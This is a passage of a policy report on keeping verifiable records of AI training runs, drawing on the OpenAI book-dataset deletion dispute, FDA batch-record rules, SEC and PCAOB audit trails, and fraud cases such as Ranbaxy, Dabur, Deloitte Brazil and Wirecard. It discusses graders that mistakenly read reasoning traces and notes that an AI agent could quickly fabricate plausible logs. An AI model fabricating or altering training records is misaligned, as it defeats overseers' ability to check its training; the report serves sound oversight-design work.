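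Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic evidence. It applies when a party should have preserved information but lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and the information cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. The judge can impose the most severe sanctions only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge may then presume that the lost information was unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party.

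### Two deleted book datasets

The copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York shows how hard it can be to establish why a developer deleted training data. According to District Judge Sidney Stein's *Opinion & Order* (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis, or LibGen, in 2018. OpenAI made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, and used these to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, more than a year before the Authors Guild sued in September 2023.

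OpenAI's lawyers told the authors in March 2024 that the company had stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and then deleted them "due to their non-use". In January 2025, an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision. OpenAI then refused to answer further questions, citing attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. In June 2025, it tried to withdraw its earlier statements and replace them with versions that did not mention non-use.

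*In Re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), a court filing, argues that OpenAI abused the privilege to hide its full reasons for deleting two training datasets. According to the filing, OpenAI called them "LibGen1" and "LibGen2" internally and says they are the only training datasets it has ever deleted. If so, OpenAI probably didn't delete them only because it wasn't using them, since a company that has trained models for years must have stopped using other datasets too. The main reason could still have been legal risk or something else.

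On 24 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege. Wang ordered the company to hand over its communications with in-house lawyers about the deletion and the internal references to LibGen it had redacted or withheld, according to the New York Daily News (2025). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) quotes Wang's view that the communications were "likely probative of willfulness". Willful infringement can raise damages to as much as $150,000 per work.

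Stein set that order aside on 6 February 2026, in the latest ruling on the deletion. He held that the statements about non-use could not waive the privilege because they revealed no legal advice, and that OpenAI had not put its state of mind at issue merely by denying willful infringement. However, OpenAI would risk the privilege if it offered evidence that its employees believed their conduct was lawful.

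Stein upheld one part of Wang's order, the rejection of the authors' argument that the messages lost their protection because they furthered a crime or fraud. Wang had found that OpenAI's deletion of the data while facing "substantial legal uncertainty" was not enough to support that argument. Both rulings concern access to lawyers' messages and do not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to preserve the datasets in mid-2022, which would depend on whether it already anticipated litigation.

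OpenAI eventually recovered versions of Books1 and Books2 and gave them to the authors, who say these are incomplete. If OpenAI had deposited a list of the datasets' file hashes with an outsider when it trained GPT-3, the parties could have checked the recovered files against the list to identify any missing or altered files. A tamper-evident log would have been less useful for establishing why OpenAI deleted the datasets. It could prove that a lawyer's memo existed in 2022, but privilege could still prevent the authors from reading it.

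The dispute over evidence widened in July 2026, when news publishers in the same litigation asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted logs of ChatGPT conversations and concealed for two years that it had tools to search its training data and outputs for their articles, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. The main question, whether training on copyrighted works is fair use, was still undecided in November, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

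### Verification and its cost

Courts test a developer's records years after training, and only if somebody sues. *Trust but Verify*, a report published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, describes how California could check developers' claims earlier. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) support SB 53's basic approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify what they say. They call on California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and settle how detailed the companies' frameworks should be.

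This approach has a clear advantage, because developers know far more than legislators about how to test their models, and methods change quickly. But California's retention rule doesn't suit it well, because an assessor who wanted to verify a summary in a transparency report would need the underlying tests, which SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep. Large developers could partly fix this by adding retention periods to their frameworks, which SB 53 requires them to follow.

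The usual objection to such duties is that they burden developers. A California Assembly committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid over-burdening startups, and the final law sets it at $500 million for the heavier duties. The Trump administration raised a broader objection in a December 2025 executive order, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of 50 conflicting state laws, as DWT reports. Developers that operate nationally can reasonably complain about having to follow several sets of deadlines and definitions.

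For the largest companies, storage itself would be affordable. A thousand checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model, with optimizer state, fill about 14,000 terabytes. At an assumed $1 per terabyte per month for slow archival storage, keeping them for five years would cost:

14,000 × $1 × 60 = $840,000

That is less than 0.2% of one year's revenue for a company at California's $500 million threshold. Faster storage at $20 per terabyte would cost $16.8 million, or about 3.4% of that revenue. Settings files, grader code and hashes are small enough that storing them costs very little.

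Security and privacy are stronger objections. Every stored checkpoint is another copy of the weights that a thief could steal, and reinforcement learning records may contain users' personal information. A law could reduce these risks by requiring developers to keep only a sample of checkpoints, or by letting them delete personal data if they log what they removed.

Developers also have a legal reason to keep fewer records, because opponents in a lawsuit can demand any relevant record that isn't privileged. Under current rules, a company that deletes its training data before it can foresee a dispute may be better off in court than a competitor that kept everything. Requiring all large developers to keep records for a fixed period would remove most of that advantage.

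## Pharmaceutical batch records

Federal rules require US drug manufacturers to record specified information during production and to keep production records for a fixed period. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these rules, which are in Part 211 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 211). They are a useful comparison for AI training because a finished tablet, like a finished set of weights, reveals little about how it was made.

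### One batch of tablets

Suppose a company wants to make 200,000 painkiller tablets from 100 kilograms of powder. With invented figures, the batch would go through these stages:

1. *Master instructions.* One person prepares the master record and signs it by hand, and a second person independently checks and signs it. Under eCFR's *§ 211.186 Master production and control records*, it must contain complete manufacturing instructions, the weight of each component and the theoretical yield, here 200,000 tablets. It also sets the yields that trigger an investigation, say anything below 95% or above 101%.
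2. *Batch record.* Staff make an accurate copy of the master record for this batch, and someone checks, dates and signs the copy.
3. *Production.* An operator weighs the active ingredient and records the weight, the date, the equipment and the ingredient's lot number. For each significant step, eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* requires the names of the person who performed it and the person who supervised or checked it. If a machine performed the step, the record names the person who checked the machine's work.
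4. *Deviations.* The instructions call for 20 minutes of mixing, but the operator mixes for 30. The operator must record and justify the difference. Under § 211.100 in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), staff document their work "at the time of performance", so they may not fill in the record at the end of the week.
5. *Yield.* The press produces 184,000 tablets, or 92% of the theoretical yield. The company must now find out what happened to the rest of the powder. If the cause could have affected other batches, the investigation must cover those too, even if they are already on sale.
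6. *Release.* A laboratory tests the identity and strength of the active ingredient. The quality control unit, a department with the authority to reject a batch, then reviews all the production records. Under eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review*, the company can't distribute the batch until this unit approves them.

The yield check is the hardest part to fake, because it compares the paperwork with the amount of powder the company bought and weighed.

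eCFR's *§ 211.180 General requirements* requires drug manufacturers to keep batch records for at least one year after the batch expires, or three years after distribution for some over-the-counter drugs without an expiry date. Manufacturers must keep the records readily available to inspectors throughout that period. At least once a year, they must also use the records to evaluate each product, including a representative number of batches "whether approved or rejected". Manufacturers must therefore keep records of rejected batches, whereas an AI developer in the EU may not have to document an abandoned training run.

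The company must also keep some of the tablets. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) calls these reserve samples and generally sets the same retention periods for them. A sample must normally be at least twice the amount needed for all the required tests. It must also stay in the same kind of packaging as the product on sale, so that it ages the same way. If a patient falls ill in 2029, a laboratory can test tablets from the same batch and compare the results with those in the file.

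### Electronic records

Many manufacturers now keep these records on computers, which makes it easier to change an entry without leaving a trace. eCFR's *§ 11.10 Controls for closed systems*, part of a separate set of rules called Part 11, therefore requires an audit trail. The software must automatically record the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and the change must not hide what was there before. If an operator corrects a weight from 50.2 to 50.0 kilograms, a reviewer must be able to see both numbers. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

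Part 11 also requires companies to limit who can use the system and, where appropriate, to have the software enforce the order of steps. For example, the software could keep the tablet press from starting until a second person has approved the mixing step.

An audit trail of this kind protects well against tampering by ordinary users. But the company runs the computer, sets its clock and appoints its administrators, and § 11.10 doesn't require it to deposit hashes with an outsider or use write-once storage. An administrator who could rewrite both the record and its audit trail might leave no evidence. The audit trail also covers only what people enter into the system, not notes they first make on paper.

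Inspectors summarize what they expect of both paper and electronic records as ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. FDA's *Auriga Research Pvt Ltd* (2026), a warning letter to a company in India, adds "complete" to the list. For a change to a grader, the principles would mean:

- *Attributable:* the entry names the engineer or coding agent that made the change, and not an account that the whole team shares.
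- *Legible:* people can still open and understand the file years later.
- *Contemporaneous:* someone made the entry when the change took effect.
- *Original:* the developer keeps the code and the exact text that the grader received, not just a summary of them.
- *Accurate:* the entry matches what happened.

Digital signatures, outside timestamps and hashes help with attribution, dating and originality, but not with accuracy.

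Regulators are revising Annex 11 of the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, the EU counterpart to Part 11. They published a draft on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October, with final publication planned from 2026, according to *Annex 11 Draft* (2025). GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that the drafting group has sorted about 2,900 comments but still has to review them in detail. The inspectors' work plan for 2026 to 2028 sets most deadlines for the wider revision of the guide in the last quarter of 2028, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA*. Until regulators adopt the new text, manufacturers have to work with the 2011 annex.

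### Ranbaxy's test dates

On 13 May 2013, the US subsidiary of Ranbaxy, an Indian generic drug maker, pleaded guilty to felony charges over drugs from two of its Indian plants. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Four of the seven counts were for knowingly making false statements to the FDA (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*).

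The false statements concerned the dates of stability tests, which show how long a drug keeps its quality. Manufacturers are supposed to test stored samples at intervals of several months. Ranbaxy had performed some tests weeks or months after the dates it reported to the FDA, and others within a few days of each other or even on the same day. Its reports still showed a normal series of tests.

Outside timestamps on the results would have made this much harder. Without them, the case owed much to Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy employee who had alerted the FDA in 2005 and later sued the company on the government's behalf. *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’* (Eban, 2013) reported that the court unsealed his lawsuit on the day of the plea.

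Ranbaxy's parent company said that the conduct was several years old and that its current managers had cooperated fully, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013). Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty to Manufacturing Adulterated Drugs* (2013) reports that the offenses included batches made in 2005 and 2006. The delay between the offenses and the plea shows a weakness of tying retention periods to a product's life. For a drug made in 2005 with a two-year shelf life, Part 211 would have let the company destroy the batch record in 2008, five years before the plea. Only the separate duty to preserve evidence for an expected legal case would have prevented this.

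### A logbook written during an inspection

The FDA found a cruder fabrication in January 2026 at a plant in western India run by Dabur India Limited, which makes over-the-counter drugs. Managers told the investigator that one production line made only a single product. When the investigator asked for the line's logbook, the company took several days to produce one, and it looked new. The investigator then found the original in the plant's document room, and it listed several other products sold in the United States. FDA's *Dabur India Limited* (2026), the warning letter that followed in July, calls the newer logbook falsified.

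FDA (2026) told Dabur in its list of observations at the end of the inspection that the false logbook covered April 2024 to December 2025, so someone had made up 21 months of entries in a few days. According to FDA, the logbook was meant to conceal that the line made several products. Dabur had never tested whether its cleaning removed one product from the line before the next was made, so traces of one drug could have ended up in another.

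The second problem was in the microbiology tests on finished products. Every record reviewed showed zero colonies of microbes, but on the first day of the inspection, the investigator saw colonies on several plates, including two with too many to count. One person counted the colonies, and nobody checked the count. The quality unit had not investigated why this kind of test had produced no failing result in five years.

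The investigator also found that a supplier had corrected the values on a certificate of test results without changing its number or date. The correction may have been innocent, since FDA describes values that someone had swapped by mistake. But anyone who saw only the second certificate would not have known about the first.

A witnessed log would have exposed the new logbook and the changed certificate without a search of the document room, because neither would have matched an earlier hash. It would not have revealed a false colony count, because detecting one requires looking at the plates.

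Dabur blamed the false logbook on poor documentation controls and weak oversight. It also said a microbiologist had mistakenly thrown away some plates that the investigator couldn't find, and that it had retrained the staff involved. The FDA rejected this response because it treated the failures as isolated mistakes. Dabur began a recall on 2 June, and three days later the FDA placed all the company's drugs on an import alert, which lets officials refuse them at the border.

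Part 211 relies heavily on the quality unit, but at Dabur the unit had signed records without checking that they matched the laboratory's data. GMP Insiders' *FDA Warning Letter Analysis* (2026) lists among the causes reviews that confirmed that records were signed but not that the data were accurate. Elsewhere, the people responsible for checking records have helped to fill them in late. *FDA Warning Letter for inadequate Batch Record Review* describes a Chinese manufacturer whose production records had blank spaces, along with sticky notes from the quality department telling operators to enter data. According to *Data Integrity Violations at an OTC Manufacturer*, the laboratory manager at a manufacturer in Thailand told the FDA that tests had been fabricated.

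### How common the findings are

*What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) reviewed 85 warning letters that the FDA posted between 1 January and 9 December 2025, all to makers of finished drugs. It found data-integrity concerns in 15% of them, or about 13 letters. The share was 60% for plants in India, 21% for China and 10% for the United States. Only about 35 of the letters went to plants outside the United States, so the figures for India and China are based on few cases.

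Earlier counts were much higher. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Form 483 Warning Letter Statistics* cites analyses that found such concerns in roughly 80% of drug manufacturing letters in fiscal year 2016 and 57% in 2018. It cautions that reviewers select and classify letters differently, so the drop doesn't prove that records have improved. None of these percentages measures how often drug companies fabricate records, because the FDA sends warning letters only to companies where it has found serious violations, and "data integrity" covers careless copying as well as fraud.

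### Applying the rules to a training run

Most parts of a batch record have a counterpart in AI training:

| Drug manufacturing | Training run | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Master instructions signed by two people | Planned configuration, including the data mix and graders | Developers often have good reasons to change the plan during a run |
| Second-person check of each significant step | Review of each mid-run change by a second engineer | Software performs most steps, far too many for people to check individually |
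| Yield within set limits | Logged work that accounts for the computing time used | Crashes and repeated steps make the totals harder to reconcile |
| Investigation of related batches | Search of other models' training for the same fault | The developer may have deleted the older records |
| Reserve samples | Kept checkpoints | Tests use up tablets but not checkpoints |
| Quality-unit approval of a batch | Approval of a model for release | No US law requires an independent unit to review the training records first |

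The second-person check would be most useful for changes to graders. If an engineer changes the reward code during a run, a colleague should read the code and a few examples of the exact text the grader receives. This might well have caught the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI, provided the colleague knew that the text must not include the reasoning trace. A second signature from someone who had read only the description of the change would have added little, as at Dabur.

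The rule on related batches might have helped too. When Anthropic found its first, smaller leak of reasoning traces in Opus 4.6, a rule like § 211.192 would have required a written investigation covering other models that might have the same fault.

A yield check could help find unlogged work. If a run used 1.38 million GPU-hours, as the run for the larger Olmo 3 model did, but its logs accounted for only 1.2 million, the developer would have to explain the other 180,000. The gap might come from crashes and failed restarts, or from a second run that nobody logged. This check would need usage figures from a source other than the training team, such as a cloud company's bill, and it would miss a run on a different cluster.

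Checkpoints kept from the middle of a run are more useful than reserve samples in one respect, because they let a verifier repeat part of the training, whereas a reserve sample comes only from the finished tablets or their active ingredient. But a model has no expiry date from which to count a retention period. A developer could count from the day it withdraws the model from service, though anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it indefinitely.

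EU drug rules distinguish reference samples, which laboratories can analyze, from retention samples, which are packaged units kept mainly for identification. According to GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Annex 19 Updated* (2026), a revision that applies from 24 September 2026 lets manufacturers keep photographs instead of retention samples if keeping the physical item is not reasonably feasible and the authority agrees. The hash of a deleted checkpoint is like such a photograph, because it can help identify another copy but nobody can test it.

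The FDA also requires facilities that compare a generic drug with the original in people to keep samples, so that it can later obtain the product the volunteers actually took. FDA's *Retention Samples* lists missing samples among the most common findings from inspections of these facilities. An outside evaluator could similarly keep a hash of the model weights it tested. If the developer released different weights, anyone with access to them could discover the substitution.

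### Inspectors and repetition

The largest difference is that government inspectors regularly visit drug plants. FDA's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* counts 3,377 routine inspections of drug and device plants in fiscal year 2025, and only 355 that followed a complaint or other sign of trouble. FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time* quotes agency figures showing that FDA inspected 34% of the Indian drug plants in its catalog and 28% of the Chinese ones in fiscal year 2024. At that rate, inspectors would visit an Indian plant about every three years.

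In May 2025, the FDA said it would stop giving foreign plants advance notice of inspections, according to Pharma Manufacturing (2025). With a week's notice, the staff at Dabur could have finished the false logbook and removed the original before anyone asked for it.

No agency routinely inspects training runs in this way. The European Commission can demand records and access to models, but it has begun with written questions. Under the White House Accord, the companies hire their own auditors. Like the investigator, an auditor could still ask for a particular record without warning and compare it with a separate source, such as the training cluster's job scheduler. A quick answer would be less reassuring than in a drug plant, because an AI agent could write 21 months of plausible log entries in minutes.

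Drug plants also make many similar batches, so inspectors know roughly what normal records look like. If 2% of culture plates usually grow colonies, for example, the chance that 300 in a row show none is 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so a long series of perfect results is a reason to look more closely. Manufacturers are also supposed to show that a process works reliably before they sell its products.

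A frontier developer trains few models, and each differs from the last in its data, size and methods, so an outsider can't easily tell whether an unusual jump in the training curve reflects a fault, an improvement or fabricated data. Activities within a run are more repetitive. A developer may score millions of episodes and approve hundreds of changes, so an auditor could ask, for example, why reviewers had never rejected a change to a grader.

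To act on Dabur's bad records, the FDA did not have to prove that the company's products had harmed anyone or failed a test. A drug is legally adulterated if the methods or controls used to make it break the manufacturing rules, even if the tablets are perfect. A similar law for AI would let a regulator block a model with missing training records however well it performed in tests, much as browsers reject unlogged certificates. But a drug company can throw away a doubtful batch and make another, whereas an AI developer might lose months of work and hundreds of millions of dollars, so a regulator might be reluctant to block a model over one missing approval.

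## Financial audit trails

US financial law regulates the daily records of firms that trade securities and the files of the auditors who check companies' accounts. The rough equivalents at an AI developer are the logs its software keeps of a training run and its staff's reviews of the results. Finance has an advantage that AI developers mostly lack, because many entries in a company's books describe a transaction with another party who keeps a separate record.

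### What brokers must keep

A broker-dealer is a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tells these firms which records to make in Rule 17a-3 and how long to keep them in Rule 17a-4. The current text of the second rule, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, sets these periods among others:

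| Broker's record | Minimum period | Closest record of a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Daily record of purchases and sales | 6 years | Step-by-step logs |
| Letters, emails and internal memos about the business | 3 years | Staff messages |
| Compliance manuals, with every revision | 3 years after the firm stops using them | Rules on what graders may read |
| Minute books | As long as the firm or a successor exists | Minutes of decisions to release a model |

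An AI developer's staff messages would be the most useful of these for explaining its decisions.

Brokers can sometimes regenerate a record instead of storing it. For 18 months, they must be able to produce reports that flag unusual activity in customers' accounts, but they may rerun a report when a regulator asks for it. If the system has changed and can't reproduce the original format, the broker must explain each change that affected the report. A similar rule would suit evaluation results. A developer could keep the checkpoint and the test in place of some of the output, provided it also recorded every change to the testing software.

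### Write-once storage and audit trails

Until the SEC changed the rule in 2022, brokers had to store electronic records exclusively in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, according to SEC guidance. The industry calls this format WORM, for "write once, read many". Sidley's *SEC Modernizes Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements* (2022) explains that the amendments, adopted on 12 October, let brokers use an audit trail instead.

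Suppose a clerk records a purchase of 500 shares at $20.00 on Monday and changes the price to $19.50 on Thursday. On write-once storage, Monday's record stays as it was and the correction is a new record. With an audit trail, the clerk can change the record itself, but the system must keep the time of the change, the clerk's identity and enough information to re-create the $20.00 entry.

The SEC said it wanted to modernize the rule as technology changed, according to Sidley. In the *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, the SEC's chair said the amendments would make it easier for the agency to examine records. They might also reduce costs for firms that already use audit trails for their everyday records, because those firms would no longer need separate write-once copies.

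Neither write-once storage nor the audit-trail option requires the broker to deposit a hash with an outsider. Write-once storage stops an employee from changing a disk, but not from filling a new disk with a different history. The rule makes a swap harder by requiring serial numbers on storage units where applicable, and a backup system or similar protection against loss, but the broker also runs the backup. An administrator might also be able to rewrite an audit trail, as an administrator in a drug plant might.

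The audit trail also covers only the records the rules require, not drafts, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes. A broker needs an audit trail for the finished daily record of trades, for example, but not for every update to it during the day. This is sensible for trades, but it could defeat the purpose for graders. If an engineer let a grader read reasoning traces at 11 a.m. and reversed the change at 3 p.m., an end-of-day record would not show the change, although the grader might have scored thousands of episodes in between. A rule for training runs would have to treat every version of the grader that scored an episode as a record.

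### The person who must provide access

A broker that keeps electronic records must file a signed promise from someone with access to those records. The signer agrees to give regulators the information they reasonably request, and to download records for them if the broker fails to. Before the amendments, the signer had to be an outside party. Now a senior executive can sign instead. The executive may appoint up to two officers and three specialists to help, but remains responsible.

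An executive is a weaker safeguard than an outsider, because the executive may have ordered the change that regulators want to find. But every outsider with permanent access gives thieves another way to reach the records, which is a greater worry when the records include a model's weights.

Companies that store a broker's records on their own servers must make a promise to the SEC too. If the broker can reach the records without the host's help, the host may promise only to facilitate an examination and not impede it. Some AI developers train on rented machines, and a similar promise from the companies that own those machines would give a regulator another way to get the logs if a developer stalled or went bankrupt.

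### The auditor's own file

Auditors examine a company's accounts and report on whether investors can rely on them. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) supervises auditors of companies that sell securities in the United States. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom (The Irish Times, *Deloitte Brazil hit with record $8m fine over false audit reports*).

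PCAOB's *AS 1215* is the standard for the auditor's own records. They must allow an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did and found, who did the work and when, and who reviewed it. They must also include serious disagreements within the team and any information on significant issues that contradicts the auditor's conclusions. A similar rule would have required OpenAI, when it studied its accidental grading of reasoning traces, to keep any results that contradicted its conclusions, though not to publish them.

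Auditors must keep the file for seven years after they release their report and must close it within 14 days of that release. The old limit was 45 days, according to the SEC. Firms that audited more than 100 companies in 2024 had to meet the new deadline first, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024. Smaller firms follow a year later, so many will first have to meet it in early 2027.

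The PCAOB gave three reasons for the earlier deadline (Federal Register, 2024). Electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones, an earlier deadline leaves less opportunity for improper alteration, and inspections can start sooner.

Once the file is closed, the auditor may add documents but may not delete anything. Each added document must include the date it was added, the preparer's name and the reason for adding it. If the file lacks evidence that the team did a piece of work, an oral explanation alone isn't enough to prove it.

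A rule like this would remove much of the doubt about evidence that AI developers compile when the EU's AI Office requests it. A developer could still write a memo in June about a decision it made in March, but the memo would have to carry its June date and explain why it was late. Because a training run can last for months, a single deadline after the model's release would leave the earliest records open to revision throughout. Closing the file after each stage or each week would work better.

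AS 1215 forbids secret changes to a closed audit file. It does not require auditors to give the PCAOB a hash of the file, so inspectors need some other way to discover such changes.

### The crimes created after Enron

Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, shredded documents about the company once an SEC inquiry was expected, according to the law firm Eisner Gorin LLP. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 under an older law, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge's instructions had set too low a standard for guilt. By then Congress had created two new offenses, in sections 1519 and 1520 of Title 18 (govinfo, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*).

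Section 1519 makes it a crime to knowingly alter, destroy, conceal or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or another matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The section applies to everyone, not only accountants, and it can apply before an investigation begins if the person acts in contemplation of one.

Section 1520 requires accountants who audit companies that issue securities to keep their working papers for five years from the end of the financial period in which they finished the audit. Anyone who knowingly and willfully breaks this rule faces up to ten years in prison. For example, if a company's financial year is the calendar year and its auditor finishes work on the 2026 accounts and releases the report on 1 March 2027, the auditor must keep the papers until the end of 2032 under section 1520 and until 1 March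 2034 under AS 1215.

An AI company employee who rewrote a grader's log to mislead the Justice Department could already face prosecution under section 1519. The section probably wouldn't apply if the employee wanted to deceive only California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office, since neither is a federal agency. It also requires intent to obstruct, so a developer that deletes old checkpoints on an ordinary schedule does not violate it.

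Auditors can commit a crime under section 1520 by knowingly discarding papers early, even if they had no investigation in mind. No equivalent law covers training records, and the Justice Department's recent memorandum on AI doesn't create one.

### Deloitte Brazil changes its papers

The PCAOB (2016) found that Deloitte's Brazilian firm had knowingly issued false audit reports on an airline's 2010 accounts. Going Concern's *Deloitte’s Brazil Firm Covered Up a Couple of Bad Audits* identifies the airline as Gol and reports that one problem was a lack of evidence for the maintenance deposits in its accounts. When the PCAOB announced an inspection in 2012, the partner in charge of the audit told junior staff to alter the working papers to hide known faults, and the firm gave the altered papers to the inspectors.

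The PCAOB's enforcement work began with information from that inspection. According to L'economista mascherato's *US auditing watchdog fines Deloitte a record $8m* (2016), a blog's copy of a Financial Times report, PCAOB enforcement director Claudius Modesti said investigators compared documents and realized that the papers had changed since the audit. Partners nevertheless testified under oath that the altered papers were the originals.

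A senior manager on the audit then told the PCAOB that the firm's leaders were obstructing the investigation. In January 2016, according to the same report, a senior manager handed over recordings of phone calls with a senior partner. In one, from 2014, the partner tells the manager to remove any evidence from the office and adds that everything they had discussed "never happened". After regulators raised their concerns, Deloitte searched its own files and found 56 altered papers from the audit and 14 from its quarterly reviews of Gol.

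Deloitte Brazil paid $8 million, the PCAOB's largest penalty at the time, and admitted that it had failed to cooperate. The PCAOB also sanctioned 12 people. The PCAOB's *Attachment to Press Release* (2016) shows that the manager who reported the obstruction had also altered papers, but received only a one-year restriction on senior audit roles. This leniency was probably worthwhile, because it gives others in a cover-up a reason to come forward.

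AS 1215 had long required auditors to date and explain later additions, and the partners ignored it. If the firm had deposited a hash of each working paper when it closed the file, inspectors in 2012 could have identified all 70 changed papers within minutes. They would still have needed the originals to learn what the changes concealed. Without hashes, the PCAOB had to rely on a surviving earlier version and on someone inside the firm willing to talk.

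### Later cases

The problem persists. In February 2025, the PCAOB permanently barred Heber Maughan, an audit partner, and imposed a $10,000 fine. Bramwell reports in *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes* that Maughan created, changed and backdated papers after the audit files' closing dates, then gave them to the PCAOB without disclosing this. The altered papers came from five audits and went to inspectors in 2020 and 2023, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions partner for altering workpapers*. Maughan led every public-company audit at the firm, so having a second partner review these files, like the second-person checks in drug plants, would have been particularly valuable.

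King & Spalding's *PCAOB Sanctions Brazilian Audit Firm for Audit Failures and Quality Control Violations* (2026) describes a July 2026 case in which the audit firm BDO Brazil failed to archive more than 40 papers on its tests of a telecommunications company's computer controls. The firm also never carried out its planned tests of manual accounting entries that had a higher risk of fraud. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

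Hashes sent to an outsider on the closing dates would have exposed Maughan's changes, but they would not have recovered papers that BDO Brazil never archived. To find that kind of gap, a checker needs a list of the team's planned work.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

An auditor can follow every record-keeping rule and still keep forged evidence. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported €1.9 billion in trust accounts, about a quarter of its total assets. Its auditor, EY, approved its financial statements for years. According to the Financial Times, between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check directly with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money, relying instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from the trustee who was said to manage the accounts.

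The accounting firm KPMG reported in April 2020, after a special audit, that it could not verify the balances. By then, Wirecard claimed that the money was at two banks in the Philippines, BDO Unibank (unrelated to the audit firm BDO) and the Bank of the Philippine Islands. EY had documents that appeared to confirm this.

In June, both banks said that Wirecard was not a customer and that the papers were forgeries. The Philippine central bank added that none of the money had entered the country's financial system. Wirecard admitted on 22 June that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency three days later.

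A hash or timestamp on the forged papers would have proved only that nobody had changed them since EY received them. The banks' own records showed that the papers were forged, and Wirecard didn't control those records. Press reports at the time linked junior bank employees to some of the forged papers, so an auditor should confirm a balance with the bank's head office, using contact details that the client did not supply.

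### Outsiders with records of a training run

If a company invents a bank balance, it also needs a false record at the bank to survive a direct check. A training run has few such counterparties, because most of its steps take place between the developer's own programs. These outsiders could supply some matching records:

| Outsider | What its records could confirm | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
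| Cloud company | How many machines ran, and when | What the machines computed |
| Power supplier | How much electricity the site used | Which jobs used it |
| Data-labelling company, which hires people to rate or write text | What its workers saw, their instructions and their answers | Whether the developer used the answers, and how automated graders worked |
| Data seller | Which files it delivered | Whether the developer trained on them |
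| Another AI company whose model acts as a grader | The exact text the grader received, if the company kept it | How the developer used the score |

Cloud and power records are most useful for revealing undeclared work. The larger Olmo 3 model took 1.38 million GPU-hours over about 56 days. At an assumed 1 kilowatt per GPU, including cooling, the run would use 1,380 megawatt-hours, an average of about 1 megawatt. If a site reported only that run but drew 2 megawatts throughout, its owner would need to explain the extra megawatt. At a site that draws 100 megawatts and runs many other jobs, a second run of the same size would add only 1% to the power draw and could easily go unnoticed.

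The same records say almost nothing about how the developer supervised the model. Suppose a model writes a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens, and the grader is a model of the same size. Generating or reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the grader reads only the answer, the episode needs roughly this many operations per parameter:

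(11,000 × 2) + (11,000 × 6) + (1,000 × 2) = 90,000

If the grader also reads the trace, that adds 20,000 operations, or 22%. But if this happens in 1.5% of episodes, the share OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the run's total rises by only 0.3%. Crashes and restarts could easily cause a larger difference, so an auditor could not expect to find the error in a cloud bill or a meter reading.

Data-labelling companies could give auditors more evidence when people do the grading. If a developer said its raters never saw reasoning traces, an auditor could ask the labelling company for its copies of the tasks, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a client's balance. However, this check would not have exposed the errors at Anthropic or OpenAI, which involved reward code and language-model graders.

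An outside AI company that hosted a grader could hold the missing evidence, because it would receive each grading request as the developer sent it. However, it might delete the text immediately for privacy reasons. A frontier developer can also use its own models as graders, so the text never leaves the company. A developer that wanted independent evidence could pay an outside company to run a sample of its grading and keep the inputs, but it would have to show that company some of its training tasks.

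After Wirecard, it would be careless for an auditor to accept copies of any of these records from the developer. The auditor should get the records directly from the supplier and ask how independent the supplier is. Some cloud companies are also large investors in the developers they host, which gives them a financial interest in what the records show. Google trains models on its own machines, so there may be no outside cloud company that can supply records of its runs.

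## Where training records can still be made up afterwards

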